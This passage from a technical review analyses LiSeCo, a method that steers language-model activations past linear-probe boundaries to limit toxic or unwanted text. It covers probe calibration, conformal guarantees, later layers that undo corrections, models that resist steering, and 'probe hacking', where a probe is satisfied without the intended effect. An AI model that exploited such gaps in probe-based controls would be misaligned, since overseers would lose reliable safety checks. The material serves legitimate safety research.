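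Repeating the deletion, as Elazar and colleagues did, had a much larger effect. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set of directions removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 4%. So the networks did depend on what the probes read, which deleting one direction had not shown. The effect was also large in two fine-tuned language models with 130 and 160 million parameters, though the results varied a lot between runs, and most runs reached the limit of 256 deletions before the attribute was fully unreadable.

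One small network was an exception. After 23 deletions, no linear probe could read parity from its activations, but the network still solved the task, presumably by using a nonlinear encoding.

A similar test would suit LiSeCo, but it would have to remove the component along $w$ from every activation, safe or unsafe, before fitting a new probe. Refitting a probe directly on the corrected activations would not work, because the correction gives all unsafe activations the same raw score, the permitted limit, and most safe activations score below it. A new probe with a bias term could place its boundary just under the limit and recover the old classification from the old direction.

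In the example with A and B, this new probe would find A and reach 80% accuracy, a sign that the activations still held information about the attribute after the correction. If a new probe does no better than guessing, the attribute has no other linear trace at that layer. If it does well, later layers could still use that information, and the user could add the new direction as a second constraint. No published LiSeCo experiment appears to include this test.

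Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the layer where deleting its direction does the most damage. In the 160-million-parameter model, on a task about nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deletion did the most harm at layer 7, with a drop of 30 points. By default, LiSeCo starts where probe accuracy levels off. This is a reasonable first guess, but only steering experiments can show whether those are the right layers.

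### Three ways to steer towards correct reasoning

Probes sometimes find the wrong direction, and another method might find the right one. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for finding a direction in a transformer with only 3 million parameters, small enough to test at many positions and components. The model was trained on a game of reaching a target by combining numbers from a set of six. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 works. Starting with 6 times 75 can lead to a dead end, and the model then has to go back.

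Linear probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right. By the end of a solution, a probe gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers then steered with the probe weights, the difference in means, and a vector optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. The main tests compared the same 256 problems with and without steering.

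The probe direction, applied to all 22 attention heads, fixed 3 answers and spoiled 7. In the main comparison, the difference in means at best fixed 5 and spoiled 4, and the optimised vector at best fixed 5 and spoiled 3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In a further test on 512 problems, more frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

The optimised vector didn't depend on a probe, so its failure suggests that the problem was not just a poor choice of direction. Correct reasoning may be a bad target for a fixed vector, because recognising that a line of calculation is hopeless doesn't determine which numbers to multiply instead. Avoiding toxicity is easier in this respect, since almost any polite continuation will do. Nwadike and colleagues also added vectors of set strengths instead of moving activations to a boundary, so their results are more informative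 about the directions than about LiSeCo's rule for the length of the correction.

### Later layers that undo an edit

Even a correction in a direction the network uses can fail if later layers reverse it. There is good evidence that layers often partly reverse each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If two updates with that similarity are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1.

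When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's opposition to it changed too. The next layer cancels the update almost completely in some directions and reinforces it in a smaller number of others. LiSeCo adds its correction to the same stream, so whether the next layer cancels or reinforces the correction may depend on which group of directions the probe weights fall into.

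*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to a network's activations and tracked the resulting displacement along that vector through the following layers. The displacement shrank roughly exponentially. The paper uses this to help explain why edits in late layers fail to influence the output. That explanation is puzzling, because a late edit passes through fewer layers that could shrink it.

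In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Probes on the activations could predict how much of the text was complete. The researchers changed this signal at layer 6 and ran the probes at all later layers. By the last layers, the readings had almost returned to their unedited values. Only edits with extreme target values left a lasting difference, which may be another reason LiSeCo works best with very strict thresholds.

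Later layers can undo an edit without detecting it, because the blanks are still visible in the input and the layers can recompute how many remain. Attention can similarly bring an insult in the prompt back into a corrected activation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that some apparent repair is opposition already present in the unedited model. If so, the repair should be partly predictable, and a controller that plans across layers could allow for it.

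Models can also compensate over the course of a text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that they sometimes returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did so explicitly, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", in 3.8% of cases. This behaviour could protect a model against malicious steering or interfere with a safety method.

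LiSeCo's repeated checks partly protect against all this. But the probes detect only changes along their own weight vectors, so they miss an attribute that returns along another direction.

### Exact placement as an experiment

LiSeCo can help show whether a probe's boundary matters, because every activation ends up in the region the user specified. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to compare classifiers. One could train several probes for the same attribute, enforce each in turn and see which one changes the text. The comparison should match the lengths of the corrections as well as the thresholds, since a probe with a longer weight vector can satisfy the same threshold with a shorter correction.

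For language, moving activations across some probe boundaries clearly changes the network's output. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested English-to-Spanish steering on 100 English samples from each of three kinds of text that differ from the probes' training data. The table gives the external scorer's average probability that the continuation was Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
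|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

These prompts were all in English, so no Spanish prompts inflate the averages. In Llama and Mistral, the probes' directions must influence the choice of language. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead, so its probes' directions also influence the choice of language, but not specifically toward Spanish.

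The evidence for toxicity and sentiment is more mixed. Setting the predicted probability near 0.01 made unsafe text less common than without control, and setting it near 0.99 made it more common, so these directions have some influence too. But neither setting made the texts all safe or all unsafe. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that an attribute can be linearly decodable without being exactly controllable in the same way.

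A successful correction also doesn't prove that the probe found the right feature. In the example with A and B, the probe's weights include a little of A, so a strict enough threshold will stop the insult. But the raw score has to fall below −63, and by then B has dropped from 1 to −9, although it was never below −1 in training. An experimenter who looked only at the insults would count this as a success. To notice the problem, they would have to compare the corrected activations with natural ones, or try a correction of the same length along another direction.

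## How probe calibration limits the guarantee

Even if the network uses the probe's direction, the probe can assign the wrong probability to an activation. The theorem still holds in that case, but LiSeCo's user states the limit as a probability, so a limit of 1% can be taken literally only if the probe's probabilities are correct.

### Accuracy and calibration

A probe is accurate if it puts most activations on the correct side of the one-half boundary. It is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $q$, a share $q$ really have the attribute:

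$$P\bigl(\text{unsafe} \mid \sigma(w\cdot x) = q\bigr) = q \quad\text{for every } q.$$

If a calibrated toxicity probe gives each of 1,000 comments a 1% probability of being toxic, about 10 of them are toxic. Calibration and accuracy don't imply each other. A probe that gave every comment a probability of 50% would be calibrated on LiSeCo's balanced training set, but it couldn't distinguish toxic comments from the rest. A probe that always predicts either 0.01% or 99.99% and is right nine times out of ten is fairly accurate but badly calibrated.

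Suppose the true log-odds of toxicity are half the probe's raw score. The two always have the same sign, so classifying at a probability threshold of one half is as accurate as the score allows. But a limit of 1% permits a raw score of $-4.60$, where the true log-odds are $-2.30$ and the true probability is 9.1%. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so nominal odds of 1 to 99 are really 1 to 9.95. To get a true probability of 1%, the user needs a raw score of $-9.19$, which means setting the limit to about 0.01%.

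| Nominal limit | Permitted raw score | True probability at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 25% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | −5.29 | 6.6% |
| 0.01% | −9.21 | 1.0% |
| 0.000001% | −18.42 | 0.01% |

The relative error grows as the limit gets stricter. The real risk is 2.5 times the stated risk at a nominal limit of 10%, and 13 times at 0.5%, LiSeCo's best setting for toxicity.

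Cheng and Amo Alonso say in a footnote that they want the probes calibrated to the scoring function, not just to binary labels. For toxicity and sentiment, they therefore train on the external scorer's ratings, which lie between 0 and 1. This limits overconfidence because the loss on a text rated 0.97 is lowest when the probe predicts 0.97 and higher when it predicts 0.9999. But the probe's probability then estimates another classifier's rating, so any miscalibration in that classifier carries over. The language labels are zeros and ones, so they don't limit overconfidence in this way. The paper reports the probes' accuracy on all three tasks but no measure of their calibration.

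The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and averages the gaps between each bin's mean prediction and its actual share of positive cases, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. With ten bins, the lowest one contains a threshold of 0.005 (0.5%) but also predictions up to 20 times higher, so even a small calibration error would be weak evidence that the probe is well calibrated near that threshold.

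A direct check needs many cases. If none of $n$ independent cases is unsafe, the true unsafe rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.5% therefore takes about 600 cases without a failure, and a claimed rate of $10^{-8}$ takes about 300 million.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides the raw score by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

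$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{T}\right)$$

One chooses $T$ to minimise the cross-entropy on labeled texts not used to train the probe. In the example above, $T = 2$ makes every probability correct. The highest raw score LiSeCo permits becomes $T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a limit of 1% now requires a raw score of at most $-9.19$. With the probe weights $(3, 4)$ and the activation $(1, 0.25)$ from the earlier example, the correction's length grows from 1.72 to 2.64, while its direction stays the same.

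For a single probe, temperature scaling changes only the nominal limit assigned to each threshold. LiSeCo could have made the same corrections without scaling by using a nominal limit of 0.01%, so a user who already tries many thresholds and keeps the best one gains nothing from it. Scaling can help more with several layers, because LiSeCo has a separate probe for each layer but uses one threshold for all of them. If one probe needs a temperature of 1 and another a temperature of 3, a real limit of 1% corresponds to raw scores of $-4.6$ and $-13.8$. A shared uncalibrated threshold is then too lenient at one layer or too strict at the other, and separate temperatures would correct this.

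Rescaling a probe's scores does not change how they rank the activations. Miao, Cho and Ungar point out in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) that temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores, adjust probabilities but cannot improve accuracy. Temperature scaling also keeps a raw score of 0 at a probability of one half, so it cannot provide the shift needed when all of a probe's scores are too high by the same amount.

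A fitted temperature also does not adapt to new kinds of input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial data, fits it once, on 400 clean samples only, because someone deploying such a model would not have corrupted data to calibrate on. A LiSeCo user likewise cannot calibrate on prompts that nobody anticipated.

### Calibration on unfamiliar text

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how well linear probes stay calibrated when the style of the text changes. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles. For each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained linear probes on the textbook versions to predict whether the answer was correct. The table gives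 the expected calibration error, averaged over the models, before and after Platt scaling, which is closely related to temperature scaling.

| Style | Raw probe | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (used in training) | 0.231 | 0.086 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 |

The probes' ranking worsened much less. A probe scored a random correct statement above a random incorrect one 78% of the time on textbook questions and about 68% in the other styles.

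After rescaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had a calibration error below 0.05, the conventional threshold for good calibration. But each error was estimated from about 100 test statements, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an error of roughly 0.08. The rescaled textbook probes may therefore be nearly calibrated. The errors before rescaling are far too large for the small sample to explain.

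Mishra and colleagues also looked for the cutoff that best separates correct from incorrect statements. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 after rounding for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. As raw scores, these are 0.6, 3.5, more than 5 and $-3.2$. Rescaling the scores cannot align the cutoffs, because three are positive and one is negative. Each style would need its own shift, and the software would have to recognise the style first. Some of the variation is noise, because they picked the cutoffs on the same 200 statements they used for testing. Still, lowering LiSeCo's threshold from 0.5 to 0.005 moves the boundary by only 5.3 in raw score, so shifts of 3 or 4 would badly misplace it.

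On other exam collections even the probes' ranking got worse, and on one of them, MedMCQA, performance was close to guessing. These probes predict medical correctness, which is probably harder to detect than toxicity, so the size of their errors may not carry over to LiSeCo.

Calibration can survive a change of setting. Miao and colleagues trained a small network, with a penalty on large weights, to predict how far a model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were from the truth, and used its predictions to correct those probabilities. This lowered the calibration error by an average of 49% on four benchmarks they had not used for training. Unlike an activation correction, theirs applies to the answer probabilities themselves, so no later layers can change its effect in unexpected ways.

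Some shifts make LiSeCo too cautious. Half of the comments in its toxicity training set are toxic, but most ordinary text is harmless. Suppose that only 2% of the text in an application is toxic, and that toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the training set. The odds of toxicity are then 49 times lower than a probe calibrated on the training set would predict, so a nominal 1% probability of toxicity is actually about 0.02%. This error could partly cancel overconfidence, but nobody has measured either for LiSeCo's probes.

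Even on familiar subject matter, the probes face a distribution shift, because they were trained on the last token of a complete text but score every new token during generation, usually in the middle of a sentence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations, both routine for a chat assistant. Inputs designed to mislead a probe can also make its probabilities unreliable.

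In the English-to-Spanish tests on unfamiliar text, meeting the probe's threshold did not guarantee a high score from the external scorer. Cheng and Amo Alonso limited the probability of English to 0.005 in every run, so after correction the probes gave Spanish a probability of at least 0.995 for every prompt. But the external scorer's average for Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.913 on text like the training data to 0.287 on code, while the averages for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B mostly held up.

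Part of Gemma's drop has other explanations. Spanish prompts may have raised its average on familiar text, as in the layer comparison. Code contains English keywords even when its comments are in another language. When Gemma wrote French or Portuguese, a low probability of English was correct.

### Calibration after a correction

Calibration is an average over a population of activations, and researchers usually measure it on natural ones, which the model produced without intervention. LiSeCo's threshold has to hold for corrected activations instead, and better calibration data would not remove this mismatch.

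Suppose an activation has two entries, $s$ and $h$, and the true log-odds of unsafe text are $0.2s + 0.8h$. In natural activations the two entries are always equal, so the true log-odds are $s$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ also outputs $s$, so it is perfectly calibrated on these activations, and testing it on natural data could not reveal a fault.

With a limit of 1%, LiSeCo moves the activation $(4, 4)$ to $(-4.6, 4)$. The probe's prediction drops from 98% to 1%, but the true log-odds are now $0.2\times(-4.6) + 0.8\times 4 = 2.28$, so the real risk is 91%. The activation $(1, 1)$ moves to $(-4.6, 1)$, where the prediction is also 1% but the real risk is 47%. A natural activation with that prediction would be $(-4.6, -4.6)$, where the real risk is 1%.

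A probe with weights $(0.2, 0.8)$ makes exactly the same predictions as the bad probe on natural activations, so no amount of natural data can distinguish them. But the good probe's corrections bring the true risk down to 1%, because its raw score equals the true log-odds everywhere.

The corrections also destroy information. Before correction, $(4, 4)$ and $(1, 1)$ had different scores, and the activation with the higher score had the higher risk. Afterwards their scores are equal. Software could preserve the difference without extra computation by recording each score before the correction. At the first controlled layer, the recorded score would come from an activation that no correction in the current pass has altered yet.

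*Linear Probes Can Guide* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of this in an image generator. The generator starts from noise and gradually forms the internal representation of an image, which a decoder turns into pixels. Linear probes on the representation can steer it towards a requested class, such as a breed of dog. One method tested in the paper, adapted from an earlier technique called DDNM, applies the smallest correction that satisfies the probe's violated constraints. This extends LiSeCo's rule to several constraints at once.

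On 1,000 class requests, the final representation satisfied the probe every time, but a separate classifier found the requested class in 0.2% of the finished images, compared with 0.1% without steering. For requests about an animal's pose, the success rate was 99.4% by the probe's measure and 16.1% by an external one, and the external rate was practically the same without steering. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch probe hacking.

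The class result comes from a very lenient requirement that the chosen class beat each of its 999 rivals by one point of raw score. If every margin is exactly one, the chosen class ranks first, but its probability is only 0.27%. The probe could therefore rank the class correctly while assigning almost all the probability to other classes, which is another example of the difference between accuracy and calibration.

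Another method in the study also moved along directions built from the probe's weights, but with a strength tuned on separate requests. It produced the right class in 93.6% of images. This suggests that the probe's directions were usable and that much of the problem was probably that the minimum correction was too small. Image generators differ from language models in many ways, but the result is consistent with the preference for strict thresholds in LiSeCo.

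### Thresholds and observed rates

If the threshold worked as a probability, the share of toxic texts would stay below it. In the 2024 experiments with LiSeCo, this held only for Mistral-7B. The samples were so small that a single toxic text made up at least 2.7% of a model's continuations that would have been toxic without correction, so the experiments could hardly have confirmed a limit of 1%, even for Mistral.

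The probes' scores correlated only weakly with those of an external toxicity classifier, at 0.38, 0.20 and 0.06 in the three models. The problem is therefore probably in how the probes rank the texts, which temperature scaling would not have fixed.

The requested probability and the share of unsafe texts agree better in the 2026 experiments, which use one scorer for both training and evaluation. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe the relation between the two as monotonic but "not identity". The shares covered the full range from 0 to 1 for language, less of it for sentiment, and the least for toxicity.

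Labels clustered at 0 and 1 cannot explain the narrow range for toxicity, because the language labels are just as extreme. Whatever the cause, relabeling the threshold cannot widen the range. If the lowest share LiSeCo reaches is 15%, for example, no setting will produce 5%. Within the range, the user at least knows which way to move the threshold.

The multilingual study shows how little a threshold's interpretation as a probability can matter. The best thresholds that Michaelov and colleagues found ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$, depending on the model. Read as failure probabilities, both ends of this range mean that failures practically never happen. Over the 1,512 test stories for a pair of languages, they differ by 0.015 expected failures, which no experiment of that size could detect.

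The two extreme thresholds correspond to raw scores of $-11.5$ and $-18.4$, so their corrections differ noticeably in length. This makes the thresholds useful for setting the steering strength, but failures such as EuroLLM's with Hindi as the target show that they aren't probabilities.

The interface would be clearer if users set the raw score directly, and better still if they set the number of standard deviations from the average natural score. Doubling the probe weights doubles both the scores and their standard deviation, so the latter setting wouldn't depend on how long someone trained the probe.

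### Adding a safety margin

The simplest remedy for an unreliable threshold is to aim past it. With a margin $m$, the condition becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\theta) \le \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - m.$$

If the true log-odds of a corrected activation never exceed the probe's raw score by more than $m$, the true probability is at most $p$. In the first example, where the true log-odds were half the raw score, a margin of 4.6 is enough to keep the true probability at or below 1%, and it lengthens each correction by $4.6/\|w\|$.

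This remedy requires knowing the largest error on corrected activations, which cannot be determined from natural data. In the example with $s$ and $h$, the activation $(4, 4)$ needs a margin of 34, because lowering $s$ by one point lowers the true log-odds by only 0.2. The nominal limit would have to be about $10^{-17}$, and $s$ would end up at $-39$, probably far outside the range the later layers have received. A margin protects against a probe whose numbers are moderately wrong, but if the probe reads the wrong entry, the margin becomes just another parameter for adjusting the correction's strength.

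### Measuring the rate on corrected generations

Users can also measure the failures directly. They run the model with LiSeCo at several settings, have an external scorer or human readers judge the finished texts, and record the share of unsafe texts at each setting. They then choose a setting by that share rather than by its nominal probability.

Calibrating the probe after correction requires a table of settings and their outcomes. Fitting a temperature to the corrected activations doesn't work, because they all have the same score and so there is no slope to fit. The outcomes in the table also reflect the effects of the later layers, the sampling and everything else the theorem leaves out.

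The measured share of unsafe texts is a good estimate for new prompts if they resemble the ones used to measure it and the model, the controlled layers and the sampling rule stay the same. A precise estimate also requires many texts. With 1,000 texts and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. LiSeCo's toxicity test sets have 160 to 186 prompts per model, so a 1% rate would produce one or two unsafe texts, too few to tell 1% from 2%.

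Conformal methods turn such measurements into a guarantee that holds for a finite sample. Suppose the user wants at most a share $\alpha$ of unsafe texts and has $n$ calibration prompts. If $k$ of them lead to unsafe text at some setting, the rule is to choose the most lenient setting for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The chance that the next prompt leads to unsafe text is then at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even if the probe is uncalibrated, and it requires no assumption about how the network responds to corrections. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next text as unsafe in advance, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample.

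For $\alpha = 1\%$, 99 prompts are enough if none leads to unsafe text, and 999 prompts allow up to nine failures. For $\alpha = 0.5\%$, the minimum is 199 prompts. LiSeCo's toxicity test sets are just too small to certify the threshold that worked best on them, even if none of their prompts led to unsafe text. Certifying $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ would take about 100 million prompts.

One of the guarantee's two conditions is that, for each prompt, a stricter setting never turns a safe text into an unsafe one. LiSeCo is known to satisfy this only on average. A user can avoid this condition by running a binomial test on each setting in order, from strictest to most lenient, but this takes more data. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 prompts without a failure.

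The second condition, which is harder to avoid, is that the calibration prompts and the new prompts must come from the same source, so that any of them could equally well have been the next one. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which calibrates language models' confidence in their own answers, notes that a shift between calibration and test data nullifies this kind of guarantee. The paper's method can still help after a shift. When the languages changed between calibration and testing, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities. But a variant that did well on familiar data was worse than the raw probabilities after a switch between sets of mathematics problems, so calibrating on the wrong data can be worse than not calibrating at all.

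Even without a distribution shift, the guarantee covers only the average failure rate over prompts. An overall rate of 1% could mean almost no failures on recipes and a 20% failure rate on hostile prompts, if hostile prompts are rare enough. A user who cares about hostile prompts has to collect enough of them to certify a setting for that group separately. The guarantee also covers only what the judge of the calibration texts counts as unsafe, so it doesn't cover unsafe text that the judge misses.

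### Retraining on corrected activations

To improve a bad probe rather than only measure its failures, one can use LiSeCo to correct activations during generation, label each corrected activation by the safety of the text that follows, and train a new probe on both corrected and natural activations.

In the example with $s$ and $h$, this works in one round. The corrected activations all have an $s$ of $-4.6$ but different values of $h$, and the labels depend on $h$. Because $s$ and $h$ are no longer equal, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ now give different predictions on the training data, and with enough examples the new probe learns the second pair. The natural activations have to stay in the training set because $s$ is constant across the corrected ones, so the probe couldn't learn the effect of $s$ from those alone.

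Retraining the probe on corrected activations assumes that a linear probe can still predict the outcome when the data includes these artificial activations. Repeated retraining also may not converge, because each new probe moves activations in a new direction, to places where its predictions may again be wrong. Labeling takes a lot of compute, since each label requires generating a whole text, and that label applies only loosely to any one of the thousands of activations behind the text.

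Retraining the probe does not by itself guarantee anything about the rate of unsafe text. But a conformal threshold is valid for any probe, so a user could retrain first and then certify a setting on fresh prompts. A better probe should reach the same certified rate with smaller corrections, or a rate that the old probe could not reach at any setting.
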